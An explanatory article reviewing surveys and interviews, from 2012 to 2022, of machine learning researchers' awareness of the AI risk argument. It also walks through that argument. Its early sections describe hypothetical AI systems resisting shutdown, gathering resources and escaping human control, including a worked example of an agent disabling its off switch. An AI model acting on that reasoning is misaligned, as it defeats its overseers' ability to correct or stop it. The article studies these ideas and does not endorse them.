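# What machine learning researchers know of AI risk arguments: surveys and interviews

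## The risk argument and how knowledge of it is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train a system on data instead of programming its behaviour by hand. Since the 2010s, survey teams and interviewers have asked people who work in the field about the core risk case, which is the argument that capable AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, resist correction, and so cause a catastrophe.

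Some teams ask whether researchers have heard of a field or a phrase, some ask how much thought they have given to the subject, and others ask how likely they think the catastrophe is. People who quote the figures often mistakenly treat them as answers to the same question.

### The core risk case

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies and governments will be able to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They will have strong incentives to do so.
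2. It is difficult to get an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. This difficulty is the alignment problem. Some systems will end up with other goals and still look good enough to deploy.
3. More intelligence will not repair a wrong goal. A system can be excellent at finding means to an end that no human would endorse.
4. Agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This claim is instrumental convergence.
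5. A capable system with an unintended goal will therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, and to take resources that people need.
6. If such systems are capable enough, or numerous enough, people will lose control of them for good.

A boat-racing game provides a harmless example of the alignment problem. Gates (2022), a Stanford researcher who interviewed machine learning researchers about the argument for AI risk, used it in a talk. The game's designers wanted the boat to win races, but they rewarded it for points. The boat learned to circle in one corner of the course, collecting bonus items as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

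Engineers would normally notice such a fault, fix it and try again. Instrumental convergence suggests this may not work, because a system that can foresee the fix has a reason to prevent it. Gates told the audience that developers might therefore get only one attempt at a fully aligned system. The argument doesn't depend on the machine being malicious or conscious, which matters later for judging whether someone has understood it.

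*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument as six premises, each conditional on the ones before. It separates two claims. The first is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The second is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity, which a reader can doubt while accepting the first.

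Carlsmith also gave the premises rough probabilities and arrived at about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Because these probabilities are multiplied together, someone can think every premise likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. For example, a person who gives each of six conditional premises an 80% chance arrives at about 26% for the conclusion.

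The steps have different origins. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and held that they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his conference presentation, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will act to stay on because it can't play chess if someone turns it off.

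Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with pioneering the idea and named it instrumental convergence. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. The thesis concerns only what is possible and leaves open which goals developers will produce. He also qualified instrumental convergence, since an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it cannot easily gather resources or has equally powerful rivals.

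In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at Berkeley, briefly presented the alignment problem and instrumental convergence together to sceptical colleagues. He wrote that the objective designers specify may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and gain resources to succeed at its task. He also gave a technical reason why a small mismatch can matter a great deal. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

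Researchers have disputed most of these steps. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members who stood up red in the face to object.

### A worked example of instrumental convergence

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish and score 10, so disabling the switch raises its expected score by 3 points. The calculation is the same whether the task is fetching coffee or proving a theorem. In general, if finishing earns *U* points and the chance of being switched off is *q*, disabling the switch raises the expected score by *q* × *U*.

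The example assumes that the agent picks whichever action has the highest expected score, knows about the switch, and can disable it without losing points. If disabling it lost the agent 4 points, the agent would leave it alone. The example also assumes that points come only from finishing, so there is no reward for obeying the operators or penalty for defying them. The result also fails for some odd goals, as Omohundro allowed, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

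The argument depends heavily on two further assumptions. The agent has no doubt that finishing the task is good, and the switch-off is a random event, like a lightning strike, that gives it no information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens without these assumptions. Its robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. Waiting never beats the better of the other two options if her decision is unrelated to the plan's value, but it helps if she presses the switch exactly when the plan would harm her.

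Using the same numbers, suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she stops the plan in the bad cases and they count as zero. A working off switch is now worth 3 points to the robot, the same amount that disabling it was worth before.

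This too depends on the human judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. In their model, a robot that is certain of the goal has a reason to bypass the human whenever it expects her to make mistakes. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), allows for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

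The arithmetic supports the claim that if an agent is of a certain kind and sure of its goal, it gains by disabling its off switch. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question, and a person can fully understand the example while doubting that it does.

### Five ways of knowing an argument

The weakest form of knowledge is having heard of the field. "AI safety" is a broad label, so someone may recognise it from work on robust image recognition without knowing the core argument for AI risk. Having heard of a term such as "AI alignment" or "instrumental convergence" is more specific knowledge, but not necessarily deeper. Gates remarked that interviewees who had heard of AI alignment would not necessarily be able to define it.

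Being able to state the argument is a stricter test, and prominent people have failed it, according to the argument's proponents. In 2014 the website Edge.org published a discussion of "the myth of AI", partly in response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long made the case for the risk, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had misunderstood the standard argument and had probably not yet read the book. MIRI was a party to the dispute, and it conceded that the participants might have been answering other arguments they had heard elsewhere. Even if they were, people who discuss the subject in public may have a different argument in mind.

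Another measure is how much a respondent has thought about the argument. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its *FAQ* on the survey includes a five-point scale for this, from "very little" to "a great deal". The question is about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so a respondent who has thought hard only about unemployment can truthfully choose a high answer.

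Accepting the argument, in whole or in part, comes last. Survey teams usually gauge acceptance by asking for an extinction-or-disempowerment estimate, the probability a respondent gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Because the estimate is about an outcome, it does not show which argument, if any, led the respondent to it.

An invented respondent shows how far these can come apart. She works on computer vision and has published at a leading conference.

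| Question | Her answer | What the pollster records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have you heard of AI safety? | Yes. She reviews papers on how driverless cars misread road signs. | Has heard of the field |
| Have you heard of "AI alignment"? | Yes. She takes it to mean making chatbots polite. | Has heard the term |
| What is the argument that advanced AI could escape human control? | "Machines will become conscious and resent us." | Cannot state the argument |
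| How much have you thought about machines smarter than people? | A lot, mostly about jobs. | Has thought about the subject |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control? | 10%, because terrorists could use it to design a virus. | Gives a substantial risk estimate |

A pollster who asked her only the first two questions would count her as informed. One who asked only for the probability might count her as a supporter of the core risk case, even though she has never heard it. If an interviewer explained it to her the next day, that would be her first exposure to the argument. Conversely, if she could recite all six steps but judged that engineers would solve the alignment problem in time, she would know the argument thoroughly and might still put the probability near zero.

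### Reading a survey of researchers

Survey teams must decide who counts as a machine learning researcher before they send out their questions. They usually choose people with papers at leading machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. The lists of papers are public, so outsiders can check the choice, and the survey team does not have to judge who is an expert. However, this definition includes a student who ran experiments for one accepted paper and excludes an engineer who builds large systems at a company without publishing. Writing a paper on, say, faster optimisation also does not make someone an expert on AI risk.

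The response rate is the share of people invited who answered. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, with rates of around 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. A low response rate can, but does not necessarily, lead to non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not.

Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited to take a survey and 300 of them know the core risk argument. Because the topic interests those 300, 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the other 700. The pollster gets 130 replies, 60 of them from people who know the argument, and reports that 46% of researchers know it, although the true share is 30%. Sending reminders until both groups reply twice as often would raise the response rate from 13% to 26%, but the reported share would still be 46%.

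Survey teams can partly guard against over-representing people already interested in AI risk. AI Impacts pays respondents, sends reminders, and describes the topic in its invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. It also checks how many people skip questions or leave halfway, and compares its risk estimates with those of respondents who say they have thought little about the subject. That comparison is a reasonable test of whether people already worried about AI are pushing up the estimates. It doesn't work for estimates of how many researchers know the argument, because prior interest in the subject is very close to what those estimates measure.

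Answers can also change with a question's wording even when its substance stays the same, which is called a framing effect. To detect one, a survey team randomly splits respondents into groups and asks each group the same question in different words. It might ask one group for the chance that machines reach some level of ability by a given year, and the other for the year in which that chance reaches 50%. Because the groups are random, a gap larger than sampling noise must come from the wording. "Have you heard of AI alignment?" and "Can you explain AI alignment?" test different knowledge, so different answers to them are not a framing effect or a sign of confusion.

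Most figures on what researchers know come from scales on which respondents rate their own familiarity with a term or argument, for instance from 1 to 5. These ratings do not measure agreement or test understanding. Two people can both choose 4 when one has read Bostrom and the other has seen the phrase in a few abstracts, and an expert who knows how much there is to read may choose a lower number than a confident beginner. A survey team can catch some overclaiming by including an invented term in the list and counting how many people say they know it. To learn whether respondents can state the argument, the team has to ask them to do so and have someone read the answers.

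## The first surveys, 2012 to 2019

In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. About half of those who answered his question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned Michie's poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where they reported their own poll from 2012 and 2013.

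### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion divided between people who worried about superintelligent AI and people who thought it was science fiction. They invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey. It asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist one day. Respondents then gave a probability to each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, adding up to 100%. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

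| Group | Answers | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% |

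Müller and Bostrom added in the "on balance bad" answers and reported that experts saw a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That average depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from the first two groups, whose members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Most people in the first group did theoretical rather than technical work. The second group did mostly technical work, but its members had gathered because they believed the field should return to pursuing general AI. The 55 answers from the other two groups average about 7% for the worst outcome alone.

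Even those 55 answers poorly represent ordinary machine learning researchers. Some came from a national society where nine in ten members did not reply, and the rest came from authors who were older and more senior than the average academic. Müller and Bostrom also counted anyone in two groups once in each, so the 170 answers came from slightly fewer than 170 people.

The invitation may have put off sceptics, since it carried Müller's and Bostrom's names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those three did not expect advanced AI later than the earlier respondents had, but they are too few to show whether sceptics were less likely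 to reply.

The poll provides almost no evidence about who knew the core risk case, because Müller and Bostrom neither described the argument nor asked whether anyone had heard it. They came closest by asking respondents to rate their expertise on the poll's questions from 0 to 9. The average was 5.85, but someone who had spent years forecasting progress in robotics could have chosen a high number without knowing the argument. Müller and Bostrom posted the paper online again in August 2025, so Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reports this same poll rather than a recent one.

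### Russell's argument in the 2016 survey

The first wave of ESPAI surveyed a population much closer to working researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded between May and June 2016. The invitation email did not mention the survey's content. The welcome page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, described a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" and did not mention dangers from AI.

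Grace and colleagues also looked up the careers of a random sample of people who had not replied. These people differed only slightly from the respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This suggests that the respondents were fairly representative in those respects, but people with similar careers can differ greatly in how much they have read about AI risk.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so fewer than 352 people answered any one of them. One set presented Stuart Russell's version of the argument. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) introduced it as a summary of "an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk". Respondents then read a passage with Russell's two points from 2014, on the alignment problem and instrumental convergence. The passage also included his remark about neglected variables and a comparison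 with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The team then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Respondents could answer no, calling the problem not real or not important, or yes, calling it moderately important, very important, or among the most important in the field.

About two thirds chose one of the three "yes" answers. Two follow-up questions asked how hard the problem was and how valuable it was to work on today, compared with other problems in AI. Only about a third thought working on it was at least as valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them considered the problem important but thought researchers' time was better spent elsewhere for now. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are many decades away could consistently hold both views.

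The survey asked researchers whether Russell's argument pointed at an important problem, and "moderately important" was enough to count as a yes. A researcher could say yes without accepting the argument's conclusion, but popular accounts have reported that 70% of leading researchers agreed with the argument. Russell's passage also left out part of the core risk case, since he wrote that the outcome could be "highly undesirable" but not that people would lose control for good. A researcher who had watched a program exploit a badly chosen reward, as the boat in the racing game did, could answer "very important" with only that sort of fault in mind.

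AI Impacts interpreted the survey as showing "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. The answers show that most respondents did not dismiss Russell's concern. They are weaker evidence about the premises, because the team asked about his two points together. A respondent who accepted the first point but rejected the second had to give one answer for both.

### Reaction and prior knowledge

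Because the team supplied the argument, the survey measured how researchers reacted to it, not whether they already knew it. Suppose 100 researchers read the passage, and 20 of them already knew the argument. If 15 of those 20 and 52 of the other 80 said it points to an important problem, the team would record 67%. The team would also record 67% if 80 already knew the argument and 52 of them said yes, along with 15 of the other 20.

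To tell the two cases apart, the team would have had to ask respondents, before showing them the argument, whether they already knew it. In the 2016 questionnaire, the team did ask how much thought people had given to "these topics", but the topics ranged from the automation of lorry driving to the speed of technological progress. An unknown number of respondents probably first met the argument in the survey, and they had a few minutes at most to consider it.

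Another question gives a glimpse of what researchers thought other people were worried about. The team asked how far concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and which misunderstandings mattered most. AI Impacts sorted 74 written answers into categories, with some answers falling into more than one:

- Thirteen respondents wrote that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress.
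- Eleven named the belief that AI will control people or come into conflict with them.
- Six named the belief that AI will be human-like or sentient.
- Five named the belief that AI will go outside its programming.

The last two beliefs are not part of the core argument for AI risk, which is that a system could cause harm by pursuing its goal effectively. Respondents who named them may have been correcting the public, or may have thought they were answering safety researchers' argument, but the team did not ask which. The eleven who named control or conflict came closer to rejecting the core argument, though their one-line answers do not show whether they had encountered the reasoning behind it.

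Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. The two surveys also defined high-level machine intelligence differently. Müller and Bostrom required machines to work in most professions as well as a typical human, while the 2016 survey required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These differences make the figures weak evidence that machine learning researchers worried far less than other experts.

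Researchers' answers about when superintelligence will arrive do not show how dangerous they think it is. Also in 2016, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI asked researchers when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists 80 responses, of which 67.5% were "more than 25 years" and 25% were "never". Etzioni published them in an article arguing that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", but he and Allan Dafoe, who worked on the 2016 ESPAI, wrote a reply saying that experts were worried. A 2017 commentary on ESPAI on the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that someone can expect advanced AI soon and think it safe, or expect it late and still want preparations to begin now.

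### Familiarity with AI safety in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers how familiar they were with AI safety research. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than a sample of non-respondents to be PhD students (33% against 20%) and to work in academia (80% against 68%), and they had fewer citations on average.

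Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI safety research as work to make AI systems more robust and trustworthy and to bring their behaviour closer to what the operator intends. They then rated their familiarity with it from 0, for someone who might be hearing of the concept for the first time, to 4, for someone who might have worked on it. Only 284 of the 524 respondents received this question.

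| Familiarity with AI safety research | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (not familiar at all) | 8 | 3% |
| 1 | 71 | 25% |
| 2 | 90 | 32% |
| 3 | 72 | 25% |
| 4 (very familiar) | 42 | 15% |
| No answer | 1 | Under 1% |

The average was about 2.2, just above the middle of the scale. Academics and industry researchers gave nearly the same ratings. People who took their first degree in the United States averaged 2.5, and those who took it in China averaged 2.0, though each group had only about 50 members.

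The table suggests that almost every researcher knew of AI safety by 2019, which is probably right for the broad field that Zhang and colleagues described. Their examples were making algorithms interpretable, making systems robust to unusual or hostile inputs, and making a system's behaviour match the operator's true intentions. Someone who had spent years protecting image classifiers from altered images had worked on AI safety under this definition and could truthfully choose 4. The hypothetical computer vision researcher in the previous section, who knew about misread road signs but had never heard the core risk case, could easily have chosen 3.

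Only the third example touches on the alignment problem. The definition and examples do not mention catastrophe or systems that resist correction or gather resources. The share of researchers who knew the core risk case could therefore have been well above or well below the 15% who called themselves very familiar. The 3% at the other end is also not an estimate of how many had never heard it.

Giving the definition first also meant that respondents who did not recognise the term "AI safety" could recognise the work it described and choose 2 or 3. The ratings are easier to compare because everyone was rating the same thing, but they don't show how many people knew the term before reading the definition.

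### Did support for safety research rise?

Zhang and colleagues also asked how much priority AI safety research should have compared with now, and 68% of respondents wanted more. They compared this with 47% in the 2016 ESPAI, though Grace and colleagues reported that figure as 48%. Zhang and colleagues described the difference as "significant growth" in support, but added that different definitions might explain it. The wording also changed in several ways between the surveys.

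| | 2016 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI safety research is | Work aimed mainly at minimising AI's potential risks and not at improving its capabilities | Work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions |
| Examples | Interpretability for safety, long-term existential risks, formal verification, policy for public benefit | Interpretability, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, alignment with the operator's true intentions |
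| Who should prioritise it | Society | For instance industry, academia and governments |
| More or much more | 48% | 68% |
| About the same | About 40% | 24% |
| Less or much less | 12% | 5% |

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the 20-point gap. The 2019 figure comes from 284 people and has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 3 percentage points. Even if only 100 people had answered the 2016 question, the gap would be about three and a half times its standard error.

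The new definition is a much more likely explanation for the rise. The 2016 definition excluded work aimed mainly at improving capabilities and gave long-term existential risks as an example of what counted, so people sceptical of those risks had a clear reason not to want more of this research. The 2019 definition covered qualities that nearly every engineer wants in a product, and its examples no longer included existential risk. If half of the people who answered "about the same" in 2016 would have preferred "more" under the later definition, the change of wording could account for the whole rise.

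Opinion may well have moved too. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by randomly splitting their respondents between the old definition and the new one. Without that split, the claim that support rose from 47% to 68% rests on comparing answers to two different questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) later allowed a cleaner comparison, because almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016.

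Wanting more safety research, in the 2019 survey's sense, also did not mean putting alignment first. In another part of the survey, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years. Making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" came tenth of thirteen, with an average of 2.35. Fairness in criminal justice came first, with 2.59. The gap is small and every issue but one averaged above 2, so respondents mildly preferred more immediate problems but still rated alignment as important.

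### Familiarity and support for safety research

If learning about AI safety persuades people that it matters, those who know more about it should want it to have higher priority. Zhang and colleagues checked for this pattern with a linear regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts one answer from another. They scored priority from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more) and familiarity from 0 to 4.

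In the first model, which used familiarity alone, each extra point of familiarity was associated with a priority score 0.100 points higher (standard error 0.049). The model predicts a score of about 0.7 for someone with no familiarity and 1.1 for someone at the top of the scale, both close to 1, which stands for "more". In the second model, which also controlled for gender, workplace, and where people had studied and worked, the figure fell to 0.086 (standard error 0.047).

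A rough 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 0.20 in the first model and from −0.01 to 0.18 in the second. Zhang and colleagues marked neither result as statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The data are therefore consistent with a weak positive relationship or none. In the second model, men scored 0.48 points lower than other respondents, a larger difference than the model predicts between the lowest and highest familiarity ratings.

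A firmer result would still not have shown that knowing more about AI safety leads people to support it. People who work on AI safety have a professional interest in more support for it, and people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it. The survey also defined the field so broadly that the result would have been little evidence about the core risk case. The familiarity scale did have some predictive value, since respondents who rated themselves more familiar were significantly more likely to want research institutions to discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work before releasing it.

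## Interviews with 97 researchers in early 2022: who had heard of the risk case

In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 researchers and asked whether they had heard of "AI safety" and what the term meant to them. Gates did not define the term, whereas Zhang and colleagues told their respondents what AI safety research was before asking how well they knew it. Gates also asked separately whether the researchers had heard of "AI alignment".

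### How Gates found and interviewed them

Ninety-two of the 97 researchers came from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. According to the project's web page, *Interviews*, Gates selected them at random from the conferences' submissions, though in the talk Gates said their papers had been accepted. The other five were outside recommendations, mostly senior people at particular organisations whose opinions on safety Gates especially wanted to hear.

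Gates sent cold emails and didn't mention risks from advanced AI in the first message, so that it would not mainly attract people already worried about them. The talk doesn't include the number of emails sent, so the response rate can't be calculated from it, and it is hard to know how much less random the sample became because people chose whether to take part.

The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with what excited and worried people about AI, and what the world might look like in at least 50 years. Three core questions followed:

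1. When, if ever, will AI be general enough to do a job such as chief executive?
2. What do you think of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous?
3. What do you think of the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous?

The second question presented the alignment problem and the third instrumental convergence, which Gates called "instrumental incentives". If there was time, Gates went on to policy and to what the researchers would like their colleagues to believe. Gates answered objections and argued back, so the interviews did not all cover the same topics, and some never reached the third question. Russia invaded Ukraine during the same weeks, which Gates thought might have made people more inclined to worry about catastrophes.

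Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang then did most of the tagging, attaching short labels to common answers in the transcripts, and Gates made occasional corrections. They did not tag blind, and Gates did not check every tag. Maheen Shermohammed analysed the results with Gates's help. The awareness figures are more reliable than most of the others because Gates went back over the answers and personally recorded a yes or no on both terms for 96 of the 97 people.

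The typical interviewee was a man of about 30 working at a North American university. Eighty-seven of the 97 were men, 57 worked in the United States and nine in Canada. Sixty-six worked only in academia, 21 only in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. Thirty-eight were PhD students and 15 were professors, ten of them assistant professors.

Judging by their websites and Google Scholar profiles, about 25 of the researchers worked on deep learning. Computer vision, applications and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) had about 19 researchers each. Many worked in more than one area. Only two described their area as the safety of advanced AI.

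### Who had heard of AI safety and AI alignment

Of the 96 people with a recorded answer, 76% (about 73) had heard of AI safety in some capacity and 41% (about 39) had heard of AI alignment. The taggers treated alignment as part of safety, so nearly everyone who had heard of alignment also counted as having heard of safety. About 34 people had heard only of AI safety, and about 23 had heard of neither.

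The two figures are easy to mix up. After the talk, an audience member asked whether Gates was surprised that 25% of researchers were unaware of the alignment problem. According to a correction in the transcript, the intended figure was 61%, the share in the interim results who had not heard of AI alignment. The 25% is close to the share who had not heard of AI safety.

Both figures probably overstate how many people knew the core risk case. Gates told the audience that very few interviewees knew the details of the alignment problem or instrumental incentives, and that the questions were often quite new to them. The interview was probably the first exposure to the argument for many of the 97, perhaps including some who had already heard the word "alignment".

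Having heard of AI safety "in some capacity" could mean many things. When Gates asked about working on alignment, at least five people said yes because they already worked on near-term safety. Shermohammed's classification of near-term safety and related areas included privacy, security, fairness and robustness. Some interviewees also took the narrower term "alignment" to mean ethics, as Gates noted in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), a companion analysis of the interviews.

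Awareness also varied by research area, seniority and workplace. Researchers in computer vision were the least likely to have heard of AI safety, while those in reinforcement learning were more likely than average to know both terms. More senior people were somewhat more likely to have heard of alignment. Gates recalled that interviewees from OpenAI and DeepMind, which openly aim to build very general AI, had heard of it, and was not surprised that people in start-ups or applied work often had not. Other interviewees had seen it mentioned on Twitter or had a colleague who worked on it. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a summary for people trying to expand the field, called the interim figure of 39% very surprising.

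### How far the sample stands for the field

With 96 answers, a rough 95% interval for the 41% runs from 31% to 51%. The figure includes the five recommended experts, who Gates said had thought about alignment "uncommonly much", so all five had presumably heard of it. Without them, about 34 of the 91 conference authors who answered, or 37%, had heard of it.

Those five experts had a much larger effect on readers' first impressions, because they gave nearly half of the eleven interviews that Gates published in May 2022 as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. One reader commented that the transcripts showed many AI researchers were well aware of the risk arguments. Gates replied that most people in the larger sample had not thought much about the distant future or heard of AI alignment.

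Besides sampling error, two possible biases could affect the 41% in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. About 39% of the interviewees were PhD students, nearly twice the share among the non-respondents whom Zhang and colleagues checked in 2019. If conference authors in 2022 were as senior as those non-respondents, Gates interviewed too many students, which would make the 41% slightly too low because senior people were more likely to know of alignment. But people willing to spend an hour talking about AI with a stranger may be more curious about its future than those who ignored the email, which would make the figure too high.

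When Gates was asked whether the sample was too Eurocentric, she acknowledged its biases but thought it was roughly what one would expect from the people who publish at these conferences. That seems fair for authors in North America and Europe, and 41% is a reasonable rough estimate of how many of them knew the term in early 2022. It is a poor estimate for researchers in China, where only four interviewees worked, and for company engineers who do not publish.

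### Interest in working on alignment

Gates also tried to find out whether the researchers would work on alignment themselves. The wording varied a lot, from "would you take any actions" to "what would motivate you to work on this?" Of the 97, 55 gave some kind of answer.

| Answer | People |
| --- | --- |
| Already working on it | 3 |
| Potentially interested, with conditions | 13 |
| No, or working only on near-term safety | 35 |
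| Did not fit these categories | 4 |
| No answer, often because Gates did not ask | 42 |

Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Some people told Gates that the field was still working out its questions.

Most of those who were not interested felt the problem was not theirs, because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples in current systems first, and others thought they were too far from the forefront of AI to contribute. One person had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing, having never found anyone else doing it.

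Of the 55 researchers with a recorded answer about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were interested, but that share overstates interest among all 97. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended not to ask those who thought very general AI would never arrive or who rejected the arguments. Gates also asked more often in later interviews. Answers are missing for a third of those who called the alignment argument valid at some point and for 68% of those who never did. If nobody without an answer would have been interested, the share would be 13 of 97, or 13%. The true figure for the sample is probably between 13% and 24%.

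The same selection makes it hard to tell whether agreement leads to interest. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 24% of those who accepted the alignment argument were potentially interested and another 8% already worked on the problem, while 31% of those who did not accept it were potentially interested. The sceptics Gates chose to ask were probably more receptive than most, so the similarity between the two groups is weak evidence that acceptance makes no difference.

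Prior awareness was at most modestly associated with interest. Among those with an answer, 36% of people who had heard of alignment were interested or already working on it, compared with 27% of those who had not. The gap was wider for AI safety, at 37% against 10%, but the group that had not heard of it included only about ten people. Eleven of the 13 potentially interested people answered a follow-up email months later, and none reported any new action at work.

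### What predicted sympathy with the arguments

In the companion analysis, Gates asked whether facts about a researcher helped predict their reaction. Researchers counted as sympathetic if they called both the alignment argument and the instrumental incentives argument valid at some point. Someone who accepted only one therefore counted the same as someone who rejected both.

| Characteristic | Relationship with sympathy |
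| --- | --- |
| Age | Almost none; unsympathetic people were perhaps a couple of years younger |
| Academia or industry | No clear difference |
| h-index | Sympathetic people had a higher average |
| University | People at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic |
| Field | Higher in statistical inference and reinforcement learning; lower in computing and language processing |
| Had heard of AI safety or alignment | Slightly more sympathetic |
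| Expected very general AI at some point | More sympathetic |

The h-index measures how often other researchers cite someone's work. A person with an h-index of 8 has eight papers with at least eight citations each. Gates took the results for h-index and university rank to mean that top researchers were more sympathetic. The university result was stronger, with a Spearman correlation of −0.37 across 67 people (*p* = 0.002). A Spearman correlation compares two rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1. This one is negative because the best university has rank 1.

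There are reasons to be cautious about the correlation with h-index (*p* = 0.002). Shermohammed calculated more than 350 correlations between people's backgrounds and their answers, without correcting for the number of tests. About 18 would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05 by chance even if none of the relationships were real, and 26 did. The h-index result is less likely to be a fluke than most of those 26, but one such result among 350 would not be remarkable. Citation counts also differ between fields, so the h-index may partly reflect what people work on.

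The results by research field are even weaker. Gates called them chaotic and did not trust most of them. Some groups were also very small, with nine members in the inference group and six in the computing group.

The results by age and sector also differed in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where researchers early in their careers and those in industry were more concerned about AI than their colleagues. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because AI Impacts asked about the probability of bad outcomes and Gates asked whether two arguments were valid.

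Researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument. Just over 60% of them called it valid, compared with a little over half of those who had not heard of alignment, and that gap is about the size of its standard error. Of the 55 people who called the argument valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Gates considered the link between awareness and agreement fairly robust because it went in the same direction for both terms and both arguments, but it is too weak to be much help in predicting whether someone will agree.

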